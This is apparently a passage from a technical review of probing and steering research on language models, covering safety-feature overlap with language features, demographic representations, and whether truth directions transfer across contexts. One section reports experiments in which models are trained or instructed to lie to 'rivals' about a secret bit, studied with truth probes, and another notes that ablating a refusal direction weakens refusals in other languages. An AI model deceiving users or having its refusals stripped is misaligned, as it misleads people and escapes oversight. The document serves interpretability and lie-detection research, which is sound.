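For German in the middle third of Llama's layers, the two lists shared no features (a Jaccard overlap of 0). But the average decoder cosine was 0.22, more than ten times what five random directions would give. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that safety and language can be entangled even when they share no features.

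Their early-layer results could serve as a stricter baseline. The "harm features" in those layers carry almost no information about whether the response will be harmful, so choosing the top five is nearly arbitrary. Yet the safety features' decoder cosines with the language features already ranged from 0.15 to 0.27 in Llama, 0.12 to 0.27 in Qwen and 0.09 to 0.22 in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar interpret these values as early coupling between safety and language. A simpler explanation is that arbitrary features from these SAEs overlap about this much, in which case the value for German is unremarkable.

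In the last third of the layers, the average cosine for harm features rose to 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but in Gemma the cosines were only around 0.08 to 0.13. The Llama and Qwen values are above the early range, so those models may have some real overlap, but the chance level could also change with depth. To test this, one could compare the language features with randomly chosen features from the same layer that are active about as often as the harm features.

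The difference between the models is hard to interpret because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen but used published ones for Gemma. They acknowledge that five features only coarsely approximate everything relevant to safety. A longer list might include shared features that the short one misses, but it would also raise the decoder cosine by chance.

They report that overlap predicts the side effects of changing safety features. They ablated the harm features in the Hindi experiment and strengthened features associated with harmless responses in the German one. In the Vietnamese experiment, they ablated the harmless features and replaced the harm features with those for Chinese.

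| Language | Model | Decoder cosine | Drop in share of lines in the right language | Highly fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Llama | 0.52 | substantial | 76% |
| Hindi | Qwen | 0.54 | substantial | 79% |
| Hindi | Gemma | 0.04 | little or none | 95% |
| German | Llama | 0.09 | 5.7 points | 92% |
| Vietnamese | Llama | 0.03 | 0.4 points | 98% |
| Vietnamese | Gemma | 0.22 | 5.1 points | 90% |
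| Vietnamese | Qwen | 0.81 | 61.3 points | 64% |

For Hindi and German, the cosine compares safety features with language features. For Vietnamese, it compares Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones.

Higher cosines mostly went with more damage, but there are only a few cases. Three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The order in the Hindi experiment isn't quite as predicted, because Llama had a slightly lower cosine than Qwen but gave fewer fluent replies.

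The Vietnamese result is also odd. Replacing Vietnamese features with Chinese ones should matter less the more similar they are. Qwen's two lists shared three of their five features, yet Qwen lost far more of its Vietnamese than the other models did. A more plausible cause is overlap with language itself, since the removed Vietnamese features and the inserted Chinese ones had cosines of about 0.46 with the features for their respective languages. Poor reconstruction could also have contributed, because each intervention replaced the model's activation with the SAE's approximation of it.

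Another comparison is more convincing because it changes the overlap directly. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar used safety features perpendicular to language identity, the share of Vietnamese changed by only about one point. But these features also reduced harmful responses by less than the original features did (12% compared with 20%), and this weaker effect could partly explain why the share of Vietnamese changed so little.

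Removing a safety direction found in one language may affect a model's behavior in another, even when the two languages' safety features overlap little. In all three models, English safety features overlapped least with those of other languages in the late layers. But in a larger Qwen model, Ivanova found that ablating the English refusal direction reduced refusals in Bashkir.

### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

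Demographic identity can be readable and well organised in a model without having much effect on its answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested this in Mistral-7B with 169 groups defined by pairs of attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every two groups of the same type, Robbani measured how much their answers differed in US opinion surveys and how much the model's activations differed between prompts describing them. The rank correlation between these two measures shows whether groups with similar opinions also have similar representations.

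The correlation was as high as 0.63 at the best locations, after correction for choosing the best of more than a thousand locations, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for combinations of race and religion. Similar wording explains some of the correlation. For instance, the names of neighbouring income brackets resemble each other. But at one attention head, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of the six types of group after Robbani controlled for wording.

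Replacing the whole identity in the prompt hardly improved the model's predictions of how the new group would answer. They moved closer to that group's real answers by an average of 0.004, less than 2% of the total prediction error of 0.37. This measure counts only movement towards the real answers, so the predictions could have changed more in other ways. A second estimate of the change, based on different questions, was 3.2% of the error, and 3.9% in an instruction-tuned version of the model. The second estimate was higher for combinations of race and political ideology, at 9.2%.

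A better match with the surveys didn't mean that the model used the information more. Robbani transplanted activations from one group's prompt into another's, one layer at a time. The effect was clearest for race and political ideology, whose matches were among the weakest. The identity types with the best match showed no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But a model that stores identity redundantly in many layers could show no effect in this test while still relying on the information.

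Part of the gap between representation and use may come from the prompts. Robbani measured how well the model's geometry matched the surveys using prompts that described a group but asked no opinion question. When the prompt included a question, the match weakened for five of the six types. For education and income, it fell from 0.67 to 0.10 at the same attention head.

A probe on that head could decode survey answers from the activations, but most of its success probably came from information about the question. Its predictions were 21 to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own. However, they recovered almost nothing about which groups agreed more with a particular statement, and averaging other groups' answers to the same question was more accurate than the probe.

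Robbani did not measure safety features and used the probabilities of answer letters rather than written replies, so a user's stated identity could still affect refusals. Robbani cites Gilg and colleagues as converging evidence that what a model represents can differ from what it uses to answer. But their main result seems closer to the opposite, since Gemma's preference direction both predicted and controlled its choices.

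### From overlap to influence and back

If two directions overlap, pushing an activation along one also moves it along the other, but later layers may be unaffected by that change or compensate for it. Overlap is therefore a good reason to check for side effects, especially if the planned push is large. But it doesn't reliably predict them, as the weak correlations in Sharma and colleagues' experiments also suggest.

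Conversely, one concept's influence on another doesn't show that their directions overlap. A persona can change refusals through any of the couplings described above, even if its direction is exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction. For the same reason, a cosine near zero doesn't show that two concepts are independent in the model.

Even if the identity and safety directions are perpendicular, the features' scores may not be statistically independent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), a paper on testing which concepts matter to a model's predictions, includes a lemma that shows this for activations spread evenly over a sphere. The components along two perpendicular axes are uncorrelated, but if one is close to its maximum, the other must be close to zero.

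Overlapping weights can also produce independent scores. Suppose two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, are jointly normal, with variances 1 and 2 and covariance −1. The scores h₁ and h₁ + h₂ have a covariance of 1 − 1 = 0, so they are independent. Yet their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), have a cosine of 0.71. We therefore can't infer from correlated scores that a profession probe and a harmfulness probe have overlapping directions.

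Transfer is better evidence of sharing, unless a confound common to both contexts explains it. When one direction predicts and steers choices under several personas, those personas share it in a practical sense, even if probes trained separately for each persona have an average cosine similarity of 0.09. They may share other directions too. Gilg and colleagues found several mutually perpendicular probes that tracked the assistant's preferences, and they claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique.

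## When does context carry a concept without a shared direction?

Gemma's personas share a preference direction, but a concept can be decodable in every context without the contexts sharing a direction for it. This happens if the concept has a different direction in each context, or if the information stays on earlier tokens until an attention head copies it. It can also seem to happen when a probe has learned a label that matches the concept in one context but not in another.

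### Two contexts, two directions

Suppose activations in context 1 are (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, while in context 2 they are (0, 1) with it and (0, −1) without it. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every positive example a score of 1 and every negative example a score of −1, so training on the pooled data produces a perfect classifier. A probe trained only in context 1 has weights along (1, 0), so it gives every activation in context 2 a score of 0 and its AUROC there is 0.5.

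To see what the pooled probe detects, let s be 1 with the concept and −1 without it, and let c be 1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2. All four activations then follow from

h = s(½, ½) + sc(½, −½)

The first term is the shared part, which doesn't depend on the context, and the second is the interaction part, which changes sign when the context changes. The pooled probe responds only to the shared part. Its direction can be used to decode the concept in both contexts, but it isn't the direction in which the concept shifts activations in either one.

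Ablating the direction of (1, 1) removes the shared part and leaves the interaction part. In context 1, the activations become (½, −½) with the concept and (−½, ½) without it, and in context 2 these are swapped. If the two contexts are equally common, the classes now have the same average over the pooled data, so no pooled probe trained with a convex loss can beat a constant prediction. Within each context, though, the classes are still 71% as far apart as before, and a new probe trained on that context separates them perfectly. That probe would have an AUROC of 0 in the other context.

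With K contexts whose directions are mutually perpendicular, the pooled probe has a cosine of 1/√K with each of them. This is 0.71 for two contexts, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the pooled probe for a hundred contexts still has an AUROC of 0.92, although it is nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction in each context. Steering along the pooled direction is weakened more, because a one-unit push moves the activation by only 0.10 along the current context's direction.

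Real contexts may well share part of a direction. If each pair of K directions has a cosine of c, their average has a cosine of √(c + (1 − c)/K) with each of them. For c = 0.2 and a large K, that is about 0.45. The average's cosine with a new context's direction is also about 0.45 if the new direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each of the others, but zero if c is zero for all pairs, including those with the new direction. So we can detect a shared part by testing a pooled probe on contexts left out of its training, but not by testing it on more examples from the same contexts.

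### Testing across conditions

Neuroscientists use a test of this kind to define an abstract representation. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) studied neural activity in monkeys performing a task. They trained decoders under some conditions and tested them under others. Several variables passed this test, but a linear classifier could decode many others from the same groups of neurons, so decodability was a much weaker property than abstraction.

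Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how well a probe transfers from the angle between the concept's directions in two contexts. Suppose that the probe points along the mean difference u₁ from context 1, and that its threshold is halfway between the class averages in context 2. If the scores in context 2 are roughly normal, the share of errors there is about

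Φ( −α|u₂| / (2σ) )

where α is the cosine between u₁ and the mean difference u₂ in context 2, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If |u₂| is four times σ, the probe gets 2% of the examples wrong when α is 1, 16% when it is 0.5, 50% when it is 0 and 84% when it is −0.5. The formula applies to mean differences, not to trained weights.

The cosine α also measures the balance between the shared and interaction parts. If these are perpendicular and have lengths S and I,

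α = (S² − I²) / (S² + I²)

In the two-context example, the lengths are equal, so α is zero. A cosine of 0.5 means the shared part has three times the squared length of the interaction part.

If a context added the same vector to every activation, the differences between activations would stay the same and there would be no interaction part. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, using about 1,000 words in 23 models. They put each word in a neutral sentence, then in sentences that direct attention to a specific aspect, such as its sensory properties or typical situations, and measured how its activation moved. Each word's activation moved in its own direction, and the first principal component accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in these movements.

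That figure probably understates what the movements have in common, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average movement first. By another of the paper's measures, the typical angle between a word's movement and the average direction was only 38 to 50 degrees. Context therefore moves words partly in a common direction and partly in ways specific to each word.

### Truth directions of different generality

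Much of the dispute about context-specific directions concerns truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different tasks and found that they transferred only when their weights were aligned. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal vectors are 90 degrees apart. The paper takes these results as evidence against a universal truth direction.

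Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that failed transfer between two probes doesn't rule out a direction that works for both datasets. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of true and false statement, such as definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. Each probe transferred well to the other kinds, but the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. We would expect this from the pooled probe (1, 1), so the result shows that a common reading direction exists, but not that truth shifts activations the same way in every dataset.

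Ying and colleagues predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) with a cosine that weights directions by the variance of the test data. The ordinary cosine gave an R² of 0.56. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the test dataset's own probe ranks the examples almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate closely with it must also rank them well. The near-perfect prediction is therefore less surprising than it looks, but it confirms that the ordinary angle between weights is a poor guide to transfer.

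They then searched for general and domain-specific directions separately, using the iterative removal of probe directions described earlier, first on all the data together and then on one domain at a time. The first general direction was 85 to 100% accurate in every domain. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in all the others. So truth has both a shared part and context-specific parts in this model.

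The general direction was worse for steering, though all the effects were small. On 1,024 factual questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, steering along domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may include variation related to sycophancy, which fits the finding that the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. This explains the result less well, because a sum such as (1, 1) should still steer the right way, only more weakly.

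How much a concept's directions have in common depends on the prompt and the model's training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructing a model to assess whether statements are true improved transfer from arithmetic to factual statements. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in base Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 after chat training.

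### Authority directions for colours and materials

Truth probes mostly provide evidence about what can be decoded from a model's representations. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether a direction from one task has the same effect on a model's choices in another. Their prompts presented false claims, such as that grass is purple, either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Models repeated the definite claims much more often.

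For each task, Shih and colleagues computed the authority direction from prompts with true claims, as the average activation for definite claims minus the average for rumours. They then took pairs of prompts with the same false claim and exchanged the component along this direction at each of eight layers. They added the effects of the two halves of the exchange and divided by the original gap in behaviour, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. On questions about what objects are made of, the task's own directions scored 57% and directions from colour questions scored 9%, compared with 4% for the best control. Results were similar on colour questions, where the task's own directions scored 74% and directions from the material questions scored 21%.

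A related experiment kept the directions for materials but took the values from colour prompts. This scored 68%, compared with 8% when the researchers broke the link between the values and authority. They conclude that authority values transfer across tasks better than directions do. However, inserting the average value for definite claims or rumours worked at least as well as using a particular prompt's value. The colour task therefore only has to supply a high or low value, and the direction that gives this value its effect comes from the materials task.

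### Shafran and Geva's three factors

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, looked for context dependence in a much larger set of concepts. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next words that express it. Suppose p contains the model's next-word probabilities, r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, and J v is the change in the words' scores caused by a small push v. The change in the concept's probability is then

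σ(J v) × σ(r) × corr(r, J v)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output overall. Its square is proportional to the side effect that Sadeghi and Becker held constant. The second factor, responsiveness, is the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 variable, √(q(1 − q)), so it depends only on the concept's current probability q. It is about 0.03 when q is 0.001 and 0.5 when q is 0.5, so the same push has much less effect when the concept's words hardly fit the text. The third factor, alignment, measures whether the push raises the scores of the concept's words rather than those of other words.

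Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, which varied with the context and had a median effective dimension between 23 and 47. Responsiveness also tightly limited steering. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

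To test alignment, Shafran and Geva took eight neutral contexts for each concept and computed the direction that best promotes the concept in each context. In the early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. They were more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When the best direction from one context was used in another, it kept less than 10% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

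This is strong evidence that the optimal direction depends on context, but it doesn't rule out a useful common direction. A direction computed from a single activation can depend on details of that activation, such as which of the concept's words fit the sentence. If the best directions have an average cosine of 0.2 between pairs, the average of many of them has a cosine of about 0.45 with each, by the earlier formula. The measure is also based on words, so a concept could keep the same direction in the middle of the model while the words that express it change.

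In a second experiment across 16,000 texts, Shafran and Geva steered along the mean difference for each concept and compared the effect when each factor was in its top quarter with the effect when it was in its bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely, so the same direction can promote a concept at one position and suppress it at another.

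They also used capacity to build probes that steer better. For each concept, they averaged the matrix that determines capacity over many contexts, kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity, and confined the probe's weights to the space these directions span. These "causal probes" had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. But the causal probes' steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, was higher by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama.

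The gain is large relative to the 3.4-point loss in accuracy, but causal probes often performed about as well as the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute. Their success also weakens the case for context dependence, because the subspace and the probe are the same for every context.

### Information that stays on earlier tokens

All of this assumes that the measured activation contains the concept, but it may not. In the nurse example, the user's profession reaches the last token of the question only through attention heads, each of which adds a_ij M h_j to position i for every earlier position j. Suppose that being a nurse changes M h_j by one unit, and that other variation along this direction has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the attention weight a_ij is 0.02 at the end of the question, a probe there has an AUROC of 0.53. If a head has a weight of 0.6 when the model later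 writes a clinical term, a probe at that token has an AUROC of 0.98. The model can therefore use the profession when it becomes relevant, even though a probe at the end of the question detects it barely better than chance.

Copying can also change the concept's direction. If profession lies along v at the word "nurse", an attention head with matrix M writes it along M v, which may be perpendicular to v. Two heads with different matrices can write the same information along different directions. A probe trained at the word "nurse" could then fail at the end of the question, even though the activations at both positions contain the profession.

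Shafran and Geva give a small example of an effect that starts at an earlier token. Their prompt says that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. They estimated how much a push at each position along the direction for green would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. The alignment was 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token. The last token had more capacity, but the estimated effect was still 3.2 times larger at "green", seven positions earlier. In these models, only attention can carry that effect to the last position. The example is a first-order estimate on one prompt, so it shows that the route exists but not how much the model normally relies on it.

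When Shih and colleagues exchanged the authority component at a single layer, the effect was smaller than when they repeated the exchange across eight layers. Later attention layers may retrieve the original information from the words that state the claim's authority. Alternatively, the information at the final position may lie along several directions, and the exchange may change only one of them. We can't tell these explanations apart without blocking attention.

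They also found authority directions that worked almost perfectly as probes across questions about countries and questions about US states, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at every layer. Intervening along these directions at one layer changed behaviour by at most 0.014 in one test and 0.038 in the other, compared with 0.454 and 0.492 for authority itself. The model may not use the shared direction, or later layers may have restored what the single-layer interventions changed.

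### A label that coincides with the concept

A probe can also fail in a new context because it never measured the intended concept. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, constructed a case in which a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change in every trial so that the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

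With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on allies is also a probe for the prescribed answer, with the same labels and weights. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is 0.1, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 0.9.

Jayabahu compared probes trained only on allies with probes trained on both groups, always at the final layer and the last prompt token.

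| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth with rivals, ally-trained probe | AUROC for truth with rivals, mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, always giving rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
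| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, always giving rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe shows that the true bit is still linearly decodable at that position, although the AUROC of 0.006 alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu notes that the mixed probes had about twice as much training data as the ally-trained ones, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may detect a copy of it rather than anything the model worked out.

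To address the second problem, Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In the instructed Gemma model, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, while a stated bit was decodable by layer 4, so the inferred bit is not just a copied token. But in this version, no model both deceived rivals reliably and had an ally-trained probe with an AUROC near zero.

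The shared and interaction terms used earlier also describe this geometry. Let s be the true bit, coded as 1 or −1, and let c be 1 for allies and −1 for rivals, so the prescribed answer is sc. Truth is the shared term and the prescribed answer is the interaction term. If the answer's component is perpendicular to truth's and twice as long, the cosine between the mean differences for allies and rivals is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6, and a probe along the allies' mean difference ranks the true bit backwards for rivals. A concept with a different direction in each context has the same geometry, so measuring angles cannot reveal that the interaction term here represents the prescribed answer.

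The ally-trained probe is worse at detecting truth than the mixed probe, but its direction probably contains more information about the answer the model is about to give. Steering results from the instructed Gemma model fit this explanation. On rival trials with a true bit of 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% when steering along the ally-trained direction at layer 32, but only from 37% to 52% along the mixed direction.

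Retraining a probe for each context can itself create differences between the probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt. Probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single probe trained on a separate reference prompt and kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, the retrained and fixed probes were both perfectly accurate with allies, but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals. Many different weights fit the ally data, and they can give very different results on the rival data.

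The same ambiguity affects less artificial cases. Ying and colleagues included a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counts as a lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 when tested on ordinary truth, at least partly because its training labels were reversed.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. This could mean that the truth direction has changed, or that the probe detects what counts as true at that point in the conversation. The paper also finds that general facts unrelated to the conversation mostly keep their representation, which makes a wholesale change of direction unlikely, because it should have affected those facts too.

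### Reasons to expect shared directions

There are also theoretical reasons to expect models to favour the same direction in every context. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) start from the fact that attention heads and the final output layer apply the same matrices in every context. If a fixed weight vector w recovers a concept everywhere, the representations of two contexts in which the concept has the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. They conclude that the relevant information always lies in a subspace determined by w alone.

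The argument establishes only a shared direction for reading the concept, which is less than the conclusion suggests. In the two-context example, w = (1, 1) recovers the concept in both contexts, so the theorem applies, yet the concept shifts activations along (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. The argument also assumes that one fixed linear readout works in all contexts, which is a large part of what is in dispute. A model could use one head to read the concept in context 1 and another in context 2.

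Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model developed the regular circular structure found in earlier work, and the linear probe succeeded. A model with a nonlinear readout can therefore use representations that a linear readout could not. Most layers of a language model contain nonlinear parts that can read the residual stream, so the model's linear interfaces constrain only some of its representations.

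Their more direct evidence is that, in most attention heads of LLaMA3-8B, the vector for a word such as "France" was more similar to the vectors for descriptions of France that don't name it than to those for descriptions of other countries. The share of such heads ranged from 86% for cartoon characters to 98% for animals. This suggests that the vectors for different wordings share a component, although vectors can be closer to others in their class than to those outside it without being nearly parallel.

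Yang and colleagues' theory gives conditions under which training aligns the directions. In a simple network with two linear layers, the cosine between the concept's directions at the end of training is

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the squared lengths of the interaction part divided by those of the shared part, in the inputs and in the training targets. If the targets treat the concept identically in every context, ν_y is zero and the directions become parallel however the inputs are arranged. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, the cosine is only one third.

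Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may not be negligible when a model learns to predict the next word, because each target is a sample from a distribution. They also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common nonlinear functions never bring the directions closer and generally move them apart. In Gemma 4, replacing the nonlinear function in one block with the identity raised the cosine for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested. Probe transfer improved by only about one percentage point on average, so this effect explains little of the poor transfer reported elsewhere.

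Directions that look unrelated may still have a common structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold a piece of the current player or the opponent, so ordinary probing gives 192 directions. They replaced these with a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three states, and one matrix M that turns the activation into a table B = M(h). The score for a state on a square is

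r · B f

These probes were 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. Using them to change a square's state also changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. The researchers could recover the separate probes' directions from the common factors.

If we treat contexts like squares, the two-context example has the same form. Let r be (1, 0) in context 1 and (0, 1) in context 2, and let f be 1 or −1. The directions are perpendicular because the context vectors are, but f is common to both contexts. With enough dimensions for r, we could write any set of directions this way, so the factorisation is informative only if it is more compact than a list of directions or predicts the direction in a new context. The Othello probes use 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, or 104 combinations, whereas the separate probes need at most 128 after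 we remove a constant that doesn't affect their predictions. That reduction is modest, and the Othello model is much simpler than a language model.

### How to find out why a probe fails to transfer

Suppose a profession probe trained on chats in which users say "I'm a nurse" has an AUROC of 0.52 on chats where a system prompt describes the user. The most useful first step is to train a new probe on the system-prompt chats, at the same layer and position.

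If the new probe also fails, the position may not contain the profession, or may contain it only in a nonlinear form. The researcher should first check that changing the profession in the prompt still changes the reply, then probe other positions, and then block attention from later tokens to the profession's tokens by setting the weights a_ij to zero. If the profession's effect disappears only when the researcher blocks attention from the reply's tokens, the model probably retrieves the information while it writes. Blocking attention to the same number of unrelated tokens controls for general disruption. If blocking has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the information may already have moved to a token between the profession and the reply.

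If the new probe works, the information is present, and the next step is to measure how its direction has changed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) takes the difference between true and false representations and measures how much its angle and length change when context is added. Both measurements would help here, because a probe can fail when the difference shrinks without rotating as well as when it rotates, and the two cases need different remedies. The angles also need the corrections for noise and shared baselines described earlier.

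With several contexts, the researcher can train a pooled probe on all but one and test it on the one left out. If the probe works there, that is evidence that the representation has a part shared across contexts. The researcher can then ablate the pooled mean difference, with the usual controls. If a probe still works within each context but fails or reverses between contexts, the representation also has an interaction part, which depends on the context. To test whether either part affects the reply, the researcher can swap values between matched prompts, first along each context's own direction and then along the other's.

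None of these tests shows that the probe measures profession. To test that, the data must include examples where profession and the likely alternatives give different labels, such as nurses who avoid medical vocabulary and users who aren't nurses but write "my sister is a nurse". The researcher can score the probe against each candidate label without retraining it. If its AUROC on these examples is 0.90 for medical vocabulary and 0.52 for profession, the probe detects vocabulary rather than profession. The researcher should then compare a mixed-context probe with a single-context probe, each trained on 700 examples, so that extra data can't explain the difference.
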